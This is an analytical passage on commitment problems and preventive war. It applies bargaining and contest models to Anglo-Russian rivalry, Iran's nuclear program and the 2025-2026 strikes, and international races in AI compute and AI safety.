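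The threat therefore stops working once too few steps remain. Suppose T had already taken one of the 14 steps when the two states made their bargain. A breach would leave 12 steps, at a loss to D of 1.94, and D would rather make concessions than fight. T would know this and break the deal. A longer transition gives the states more time to reach a bargain. With 20 steps of 0.035, they could wait until T had taken six. Grand bargains can thus follow years of appeasement, as long as much of the transition is still ahead.

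D is also tempted to cheat, by cutting T's share once T has spent its money on other things. T would then start arming again in the next period, and war would follow. As in the nuclear deals, D keeps to the deal because T can resume arming.

The size of a step affects the bargain, although it does not affect the condition for war. If one step in the example were worth more than 0.23, T would rather take it and fight than accept anything D would offer. A bargain also cannot stop growth that T does not choose. A deal that gave T 0.40 from the start could survive a further exogenous shift of up to 0.18, but beyond that they would have to renegotiate.

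Wherever a threat of war supports a grand bargain in this model, war is also a possible outcome, and the model doesn't determine which will happen. D fights if it expects T to arm no matter what D offers, but the two can reach a bargain if each expects the other to keep it.

Appeasement has had a bad reputation since the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The usual objection is that giving way to one rival invites challenges from others. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) showed that this objection can fail when a state with limited resources faces several challengers, because it may have to give way in one place to deter rivals elsewhere. In the model of Frendem and colleagues, appeasement can be rational even with a single rival, when the transition is short. The weakness of appeasement is that it settles only the current demand.

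### Britain and Russia in Central Asia, 1869 to 1907

After losing the Crimean War in 1856, Russia turned increasingly toward Central Asia. The rebellion of 1857 had shown how fragile British rule in India was, and British leaders feared that even a small Russian force could destabilize it, though they did not expect a full-scale invasion. Frendem and colleagues identify four major British concessions in the rivalry that followed. They classify those of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement and the Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 as a grand bargain.

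The crisis of 1885 is typical of the earlier concessions. Britain had committed to defending Afghanistan, but Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on a disputed border. The prime minister, William Gladstone, got emergency funds from parliament in case of war, but kept negotiating. Russia kept Panjdeh and gave up a claim farther east. The agreement did not restrict Russian troops or railways, and Russia soon made new demands elsewhere on the Afghan border.

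Russian railways changed British expectations. By 1898 Russian trains could run as far as Tashkent, and Russia planned a further stretch to Termez, on the Afghan frontier. By 1907 the British War Office thought a few more connecting lines would let Russia send an almost unlimited number of men anywhere in the region.

In 1902 Edward Grey, who later negotiated the convention as foreign secretary, set out three options for Britain. It could resist Russia everywhere in Asia, at a serious risk of war. It could seek one agreement covering all their disputes there. Or it could go on making separate concessions, which Grey called "intolerable" because Britain gave way each time and got only hostility in return. He preferred the general agreement but was not sure that Russia would accept one. Lord Curzon, who governed India, thought no Russian government would ever limit its expansion.

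Britain and Russia came close to war in October 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently by accident. Several British ministers argued for war and the navy prepared to intercept the fleet at Gibraltar, but the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, settled the matter by getting an apology and compensation from Russia.

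The convention of 1907 covered Iran, Afghanistan and Tibet, an area of about 3.5 million square kilometers. Russia promised not to build railways in the British sphere or seek a port on the Indian Ocean. Its foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, told the British that any Russian action in Afghanistan after the signing would be an act of war. Russia made no significant new demands in Central Asia and dropped the line to Termez.

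The case is good evidence that leaders can see a general settlement and a confrontation as alternative solutions to the same problem, and reject piecemeal concessions as worse than either. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Grey's first option was resistance that might lead to war, not a decision to start one. The ministers whom Frendem and colleagues quote worried about what Russia would gain, not about compensating it for the cost of its railways, so the case gives little support to the new explanation of war. British policy also changed when Russia's growth seemed about to speed up, which fits the older emphasis on rapid shifts.

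Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 complicates the story, because it should have made Britain less anxious. Frendem and colleagues answer that British diplomats drew a different lesson, because Russia had kept an army of 250,000 men in the field more than 3,000 miles away using a single railway line. Germany's rise is also a complication, because it gave Britain a separate reason to settle with Russia, as Treisman's argument would suggest. Germany rarely came up in the negotiations, but Grey did think that an understanding with Russia and France could help to check it. Frendem and colleagues treat a new competitor as one of the shocks that make both war and a grand bargain more likely. That is reasonable, but it means that almost any cause of the settlement could count in the theory's favor. It is also impossible to know how long the bargain would have lasted, because the Soviet government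 renounced the tsar's treaties in 1918.

### The weak statistical link

Many states have risen quickly without being attacked. When American power grew fastest in the nineteenth century, Britain gave up much of its influence in the Western Hemisphere. Japan's rapid growth in the 1980s also ended peacefully.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, which measured expected rather than actual shifts in power, found that a state is more likely to be attacked if others expect it to become stronger. But Frendem and colleagues report that even this measure explains less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict. They argue that the link should be weak if states facing the same shift sometimes fight and sometimes strike a bargain. Debs and Monteiro's argument also implies a weak link, since states that expect to be attacked for arming may never start. Wars are also so rare that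 any single cause would explain little about when they happen. The statistics are consistent with all three explanations and do not favor the newest one.

Some of the variation depends on what the states are disputing. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* (2017) finds that when the weaker of two states holds disputed territory, conflict becomes more likely as the other grows stronger. This suggests that a rise in power is more dangerous when the rising state has an obvious claim to press.

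Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, doubted that foreseeable shifts in power could cause great wars. If everyone can see a state rising, its rivals should meet its demands as it rises, so grievances should not build up. A state that foresaw a long and bloody war would also not start it. They concluded that shifts in power cause small wars, some of which grow when other great powers join, as Austria's war with Serbia did in 1914. A declining state that plans a limited strike may therefore start a much larger war.

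Historical data can't include attacks that would have happened if a state had not been too afraid to arm, but experiments avoid this problem. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising side was more likely to win a war in the second stage. The players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when they could communicate or play repeatedly. When fighting was very costly and the rising side's first offer was large enough, there was almost no war. These results support the basic logic of the commitment problem. However, the players did not choose the shift, and it came in one step, so the experiment did not test whether many small steps have the same effect.

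### Compute as a jump or a series of steps

Spending on compute looks like a series of steps, because developers pay for new chips and data centers every year. Rivals can see much of the construction. If each year's addition brought a modest gain in military power, no single year's gain would justify an attack. The danger would come from a race that neither side expected to end, and the best time for a grand bargain would be while most of the buildout was still ahead. A new data center also takes time to build, so a rival can respond before the center is running, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

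The comparison changes if power does not rise in step with compute. At some level of capability, AI might give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The earlier years of spending would then resemble the early stages of a weapons program, and the last step might shift power too much for any bargain to offset. A rival that watches only the spending cannot tell whether power will rise gradually or jump, because the same purchases would come first in both cases.

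## Iran, 2015 to 2026: a monitored program that was attacked

Uranium enrichment creates a similar doubt, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power plant or material for a bomb. Iran operated its centrifuges under international inspection for years. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. This history fits poorly with Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state does not make an investment that its rival would see and fight to stop.

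### A deal that bought time

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most power plants and about 90 percent for a bomb. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than about 203 kilograms of it. Iran also accepted wider inspections, and in return the other governments lifted sanctions.

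The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. That gave Iran's rivals more chances to catch a dash for a bomb. If they had a 20 percent chance of noticing one each month, they would catch 36 percent of two-month dashes and 93 percent of year-long ones before Iran had enough material.

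In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its weapons program in exchange for concessions, as in Spaniel's theory. Bas and Coe would call it a late deal because Iran was already so close to a weapon. Iran's ability to resume the program should have led the United States to keep making concessions, but the United States withdrew on 8 May 2018, as The Conversation's *Iran-US nuclear talks may fail due to both nations’ red lines* (2026) recounts. Inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. President Trump expected renewed sanctions to win a broader agreement that would also cover Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported. A model with a single disputed good leaves out this motive, as in the Libyan case.

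Iran resumed its program, as the models predict, but slowly. It kept to the limits for about a year and then broke them one at a time. It passed the stockpile limit in July 2019, reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021, and reached 60 percent that April. Iran announced these steps and let inspectors measure the uranium, which looks more like pressure for a new deal than an attempt to build a bomb quickly.

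### What inspectors could see by June 2025

Iran reduced the inspectors' access as it enriched uranium further. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rules that let inspectors visit undeclared locations and required it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, so they no longer knew how many Iran had. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* reported that by September 2024 Iran was barring enrichment experts from the inspection team and had gone years without explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites.

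But inspectors could still see the uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, almost 50 times the old limit. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98 percent. The 60 percent uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. By the standard formula, uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already had about 60 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and uranium enriched to 60 percent has had about 97 percent. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could probably make enough material for a first bomb in less than a week. With the same 20 percent monthly chance of noticing, Iran's rivals would detect a one-week effort only about 5 percent of the time.

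The United States and Iran held five rounds of indirect talks in spring 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and Israel's campaign ended on 24 June.

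### Why the attack came then

Bas and Coe's timing model predicts a strike when the target seems close to success. Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown by more than half that spring, but Iran had already been enriching to that level for four years. By the standard that Bas and Coe applied to Osirak and al-Kibar, Iran had nearly finished the first stage, though there was no public proof that it was building a weapon.

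Iran had also become easier to attack. Israel had weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, the two main groups that might have retaliated for Iran, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defense. In the earlier example based on Bas and Coe's model, halving the deterrer's own cost of war lowers the threshold for an attack from an 11 percent chance of completion to under 7 percent. An attack could therefore have become more likely in 2025 even if the program had not advanced. The growing stockpile and the lower cost of war would both have made an attack more likely at about the same time, so the date alone cannot show which mattered more.

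Iran may also have overestimated how much a war would hurt its rivals, the mistake that makes deterrence fail in Debs and Monteiro's model. If it was counting on its allies to make an attack too damaging for those rivals, it may not have lowered that estimate quickly when the allies collapsed.

### How much time the strikes bought

Official estimates of the damage in June 2025 varied. American officials said the strikes had set the program back around two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months. Israeli intelligence judged that the program was damaged but not destroyed. Iran at first called the damage superficial and later serious. According to ThePrint, the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two.

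The length of the delay corresponds to N, the effectiveness of a strike. If one period lasts six months and the discount factor is 0.9, a strike that delays the program by two years in Debs and Monteiro's repeated game justifies a cost of war about twice as high as one that delays it by six months.

By late 2026 the evidence on rebuilding favored the longer estimate. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged facility since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). His statement covered buildings, but the uranium stockpile is harder to account for. Inspectors last saw it on 10 June 2025, as The New Indian Express' *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* reports, and nobody outside Iran can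 say with confidence where all of it is. If Iran can still reach the uranium and has enough working centrifuges, it could need far less time than the damage to its large plants suggests.

The agency also cannot locate the new Isfahan plant. Its inspectors have never visited the plant, and Iran says only that the plant was attacked. In November 2026 the agency again reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps its more highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The vehicles could be moving uranium or could be there for an unrelated reason.

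### The second war

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that month. On 20 November the agency's board passed a new resolution on Iran, and Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day.

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked. According to *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (Goel, 2026), they opened with nearly 900 airstrikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, eliminate its navy and keep it from getting nuclear weapons.

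Debs and Monteiro's repeated game does not explain this attack well, because the deterrer has no reason to strike again while the target is still recovering. If the June 2025 attack had set the program back two years, the next one should not have come after eight months. Either American leaders did not trust their own estimate of the delay, or they had aims beyond the nuclear program. Another possible explanation, from Bas and Coe's model, is that the United States attacked on suspicion after months without news. But the deterrer in that model becomes suspicious because it knows the target is working on a weapon, and inspectors in Iran had seen no rebuilding.

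The easy victory of June 2025 may also have made a larger war look easy, as the Gulf War of 1991 did before the invasion of Iraq. But in the second war, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies, and attacked American bases across the region. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum in June, but talks in Switzerland that month showed that they had settled little. Vance announced that inspectors would return, while Iran said it would deal with them only under its existing safeguards and its own laws, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The two sides also disagreed about whether the United States had already released Iranian assets or would do so only after further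 commitments.

The memorandum broke down within weeks. In early July, Iran attacked ships in the strait and the United States resumed its strikes (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). Washington later bombed less and relied more on a blockade of Iranian ports (Arab News, *Iran tells US there is no military solution to Middle East war*). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and that the war was "militarily, effectively over." On 1 December, Qatar was still trying to revive the talks (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

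### Seeing capacity and seeing intent

Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but not what its leaders meant to do with it. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran denies ever wanting a bomb. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not restarted the program he suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked three months later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. Trump said Gabbard was wrong. Both leaders and the American agencies saw the same nuclear capacity but disagreed about what Iran had decided to do with it.

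Debs and Monteiro's model has only one decision, so seeing an investment is the same as seeing an attempt to shift power. Iran's program involved at least two decisions. The first was to build up enrichment, which was slow, expensive and mostly visible. The second was whether to make a weapon, which would have been quick and easier to hide.

Completing the first step makes the second harder to deter. If the target in the earlier two-period example has already spent 0.04 of the 0.05 its program costs, the share of investments the deterrer has to catch rises from 86 to 97 percent. The final step is also shorter, so the deterrer is less likely to catch it. A deterrer can therefore see nearly everything the target has built and still face the danger of hidden investment. Iran could also have stopped where it was, since capacity short of a weapon gave it something to bargain with. It is hard for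 outsiders to tell a state that plans to stop from one that is waiting for a chance to finish.

This partly defends the theory, because the model predicts peace only if the deterrer sees the decisive investment in time to stop it, and in Iran the deterrer might not have. But a defender of the theory could say after almost any attack that the decisive step was still hidden. The theory is testable only if it specifies beforehand which step the rival must be able to see.

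### Whether inspections helped the attackers

Iran's government argues that IAEA inspections help its attackers. In a statement carried by Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, refused to provide detailed information about sites that were still under threat. His mission claimed in a separate statement, also reported by Mehr, that the information the IAEA collects will certainly serve further attacks. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suspected that inspectors wanted to visit the bombed sites to measure how well American weapons had worked.

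Seven of the damaged facilities had held nuclear material that Iran had declared, so inspectors knew them well, but the attackers may not have needed the agency's data to find them. Western intelligence services had found Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, and large enrichment plants are hard to hide from states that spend heavily on looking for them. Inspection reports probably revealed more about how far the program had advanced than about where it was. Israel and everyone else could see Iran's progress in the stockpile figures.

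Gharibabadi's suspicion is more plausible for inspections after an attack. An inspector who visits a bombed site learns what survived, and the attacker would like to know that before deciding whether to bomb again. In Bas and Coe's model, a target that has made little progress gains from showing how little it has made, so Iran's refusal could be a sign that it has something left to protect. The sign is weak, though, because a government that expects another attack whatever it reveals would also refuse.

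### Three readings of the failure

Some evidence supports blaming the attack on a lack of transparency. Iran hid its centrifuge production, failed to answer questions about old sites and declared a new plant only the day before the first attack. Fuller inspections might have lowered its rivals' fear of a secret plant. But inspectors had counted almost all of Iran's most highly enriched uranium shortly before Israel attacked, so a lack of transparency explains the mistrust after June 2025 better than it explains the attack.

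A failure of commitment explains more. The United States left a deal that Iran was keeping, which showed Iran that American concessions could disappear after an election. Iran could not convincingly promise never to use its capacity. Its rivals then attacked twice during negotiations. Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear spokesman, says that many decision-makers in Tehran now see membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an "existential vulnerability," according to the Tehran Times' *Trust in NP is steadily eroding*. He is not a neutral witness, but the reasoning follows from the models, in which a state gains less from holding back if the deterrer may attack it anyway.

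Iran's weakness in 2026 suggests an explanation that needs neither problem. A government that sees a hostile state at its weakest may attack to settle many disputes at once, of which the nuclear program is only one. The Atlantic Council's *A misguided war, a flawed deal, and a dangerous future* argues that circumstances had perhaps never been better for combining American power with diplomacy, since Iran had lost allies and air defenses and its people seemed ready to rise up. It supports the 2025 strikes but criticizes both the 2018 withdrawal and the second war.

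The first attack fits a commitment problem that became more dangerous when war seemed likely to bring few losses. The second looks more like an attempt to exploit Iran's weakness, because Trump's aims went well beyond the nuclear program and Iran was not visibly rebuilding it. According to Sky News Arabia, Trump said in late November 2026 that any new American strike would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. He added that the United States had seen no real activity there.

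## 2016 to 2026: race and contest models applied to spending on compute

AI chips, like Iran's centrifuges, have both civilian and military uses. But a data center can earn back much of its cost from paying customers, so a company may build one without considering national power. A foreign government that sees the construction still has to judge how much of it amounts to arming. Economists study such rivalries with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending into a chance of winning a prize.

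### How much two rivals spend

In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, the same rule that Jackson and Morelli used for arms. If two rivals spend x and y on a prize worth V, the expected payoff of the one that spends x is

Vx/(x + y) − x.

It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so y = x, the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, and each spends V/4.

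Suppose the prize is worth 100. If each side spends 10, either could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent by spending 1 more, a gain worth 2.4. If each spends 25, spending 1 more gains only about 1, so neither does. Each then expects to win 50, which leaves 25 after its spending. Both would do better if they spent nothing and tossed a coin for the prize, but then either could win it outright by spending a tiny amount.

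The result depends on how reliably extra spending wins. With an exponent m, called decisiveness, the first side's chance of winning becomes x^m/(x^m + y^m). A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1 and 80 percent if m is 2. Equal rivals each spend mV/4, where V is the value of the prize, so when m is 2 their combined spending equals V. Above 2, no fixed level of spending is stable and the rivals have to choose their spending at random, as countries sometimes do in Jackson and Morelli's model.

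### When customers pay most of the bill

If commercial revenue repays a share s of each side's outlay, a dollar of spending costs 1 − s dollars, and with m = 1 each side spends V/(4(1 − s)). This extension is illustrative arithmetic, not a published result.

| Share repaid, s | Each side's spending | Each side's cost after revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 0.5 | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 0.8 | 1.25V | 0.25V |
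| 0.9 | 2.50V | 0.25V |

When customers repay 80 percent of the spending, each side spends more than the prize is worth, but its spending net of repayment is no higher than it would be without customers. This result depends on the return on the last dollar spent. If a company's early data centers are very profitable and its latest ones are not, the rivalry mainly explains the latest ones. If even the last dollar pays for itself, the company would build without any strategic prize, and the formula no longer sets a limit on spending.

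In Powell's 1993 model, by contrast, a state that buys arms has less to consume, so its military budget is good evidence of how much it will sacrifice for power. Compute spending is much weaker evidence. If a state values the prize at V and spends 1.25V on compute, an observer who treated all of that spending as arming would conclude that the state values the prize at 5V.

Total AI investment does not show how much is spent for strategic advantage, because customers may repay some of it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs projection of $200 billion a year in private investment. The projection is old, but the same calculation works for any total. Suppose two equal rivals each spend $100 billion, and the part customers don't repay equals a quarter of the prize's value to each rival. The prize would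 be worth $400 billion to each if customers repaid nothing, but only $80 billion if they repaid 80 percent. If customers repaid everything, there might be no strategic prize.

Political arguments often cite AI investment as evidence of an international race without separating out the commercial reasons for it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 against pausing work on superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human abilities in almost every field. The institute cited the Chinese technology company Alibaba's announced plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and presumably expects customers to pay for some of what it builds. Rivalry between companies in the same country makes the reasons for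 spending even harder to separate, because these companies would compete for customers even without a foreign rival.

A rival still can't dismiss compute spending because it is commercial, since the chance of winning depends on total spending, including what customers repay. Suppose customers repay 80 percent of one side's spending and none of the other's. The side with customers spends 0.69V, its rival spends 0.14V, and the first side wins five times out of six. After revenue, each side's net spending is 0.14V. A large commercial market can therefore produce a large, unintended shift in power. On Fearon's argument, a declining state would worry about this as much as about a deliberate buildup.

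Revenue also makes a program much harder to deter, but only if the revenue would survive an attack. Suppose customers repaid 80 percent of the target's cost in Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, whether or not the deterrer attacked. The share of investments that the deterrer has to detect would rise from 86 to 97 percent, just as it does when the target has already spent 80 percent of the cost. If an attack destroyed the revenue along with the data center, the share would rise to only 87.5 percent.

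### Cutting corners on safety

Most formal models of an AI race omit spending and focus on how much danger the racers will accept. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) established this approach. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

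The winner's safety level equals its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the probability of disaster when no team knows anyone's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows everyone's. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

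| Enmity, e | Importance of capability, µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.4. But when enmity and capability matter less, as in the last row, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

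These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same kinds of payoff but replaces that assumption with a contest function for two states, in which a state's chance of winning depends on the difference between their scores. A decisiveness parameter controls how much a small lead raises that chance. A lead of 0.4 gives a 60 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and 98 percent if it is 10.

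When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes a disaster more likely than private information does only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the reduction in competition outweighs the cuts to safety. They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

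The result that applies to AI depends on how progress happens. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If more compute reliably produces better AI, the race is more decisive, and learning that a rival is close would be more dangerous. If the next advance depends on an unpredictable discovery, the same information is more likely to make the race less dangerous.

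Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first American nuclear weapons, despite worries about the project's safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information might have slowed the race, because Germany was further behind than the Americans feared.

Neither model explains why a country builds data centers. In both, capability comes from chance or from existing resources, and the only choice is how much of the lead to give up for safety. In this respect they resemble the older models in which power shifts are exogenous.

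### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

In more recent models, countries choose whether to speed up, deploy or pause. Their predictions differ on whether the prospect of a catastrophe would restrain any country. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about what a country achieves by holding back alone.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon work at RAND, an American research organization. In their model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives A, the other receives B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. Both prefer to accelerate, whatever the other does,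 if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 1.6. If c is 1, each country gets 6 when both hold back, but could get 6.6 by accelerating alone. Both therefore accelerate and get 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 2, accelerating alone brings only 5.6, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will too, because it gets 4 by accelerating and 2.4 by holding back.

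Both countries may still accelerate however large the cost c is, because the whole cost arises as soon as one of them does. A second country that joins the race improves its own chances and adds no danger. If it did add danger and the cost were large enough, one country might hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second racer adds no danger among those that future work could change.

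Commercial revenue can upset cooperation in their repeated version. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect a return on their progress so far. Let C be the return to each when both hold back (here C is not the cost of war), and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If the countries stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable if

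[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When c is 2 and p is 0.9, restraint fails if a country earns just 0.045 more per round by accelerating alone. AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, so even small earnings can add up before it does. A country could therefore race mainly for the revenue, even though both countries agree that the race is too dangerous. Conversely, when c is 1, restraint can hold if it earns at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating, as it might if customers preferred safer products.

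Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the paper's model, two states each decide when to deploy AGI, and more time for safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. The state that deploys first pays for deployment and takes most or all of the prize if the AGI is safe. If the AGI is unsafe, both states suffer equally.

Suppose deployment costs 1 and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. The first state to deploy wins the whole prize, worth 4, if the AGI is safe, and each state loses 10 if there is a catastrophe. The first state then expects 2 from the prize, minus 5 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for deployment, for a total of −4. The other state expects −5. Each would rather deploy first, even though it expects a loss from doing so. If each state would instead lose 100 in a catastrophe, the totals are −49 and −50, and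 each would still rather deploy first.

In this example, states race to deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, however severe a catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected value for a state only if the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". A more severe catastrophe widens this range without making states more careful. For this reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

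The harm from a catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares only going first with going second, leaving out the possibility that neither state deploys. In the example, a reliable agreement to wait would give each state 0, far better than −4. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way. That is reasonable for a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but it applies much less to the years of investment beforehand, when either state could still change course.

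The costs also cancel only if both states are equally careful. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it becomes more eager to go first as the potential catastrophe gets larger. Tan's equations also imply that a state may prefer to let its rival win, which in the example happens when it gives the rival more than a 60 percent chance of deploying safely.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the second state were sure to get about 45 percent of it, neither would deploy until the prize was worth at least 22, the point at which the two states together would gain. But this remedy has a commitment problem, because a state whose AGI gave it a decisive advantage would have little reason to hand over 45 percent afterward. Tan's other remedy, a large deposit that a state loses if it deploys without a safety certificate, needs an authority strong enough to take the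 money.

### A pause in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues find more room for restraint. In their model, each of two states can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make the technology safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose the same amount in a catastrophe. The winner is determined by a contest function based on the gap in capability.

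When two equally capable states compete, the winner takes everything, and small leads matter a great deal, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Racing gives a state less of an edge when technical progress is more uncertain. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

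A gap in capability can lead one state to pause while the other races. Suppose the stronger state would win 80 percent of the time if both chose the same policy, and a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. The stronger state pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state races, because skipping safety precautions gives it the best chance of catching up.

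Catastrophe matters in this model because a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then certain to be safe. In an equal contest under the first set of assumptions, a pausing state beats a racing rival about 18 percent of the time. In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger this way. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint reduces the danger only if both countries practice it. Roussel and colleagues' prediction therefore applies to slower, safer development that might still come first. A moratorium that actually stopped a state's work would give it no chance of winning while its rival continued, and would be harder to justify by self-interest.

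Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause may be closer than many people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is rising. They cite expert statements, polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence that the worry has spread, but it does not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, and a state can sign a declaration without slowing down.

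### What changes when a rival can attack

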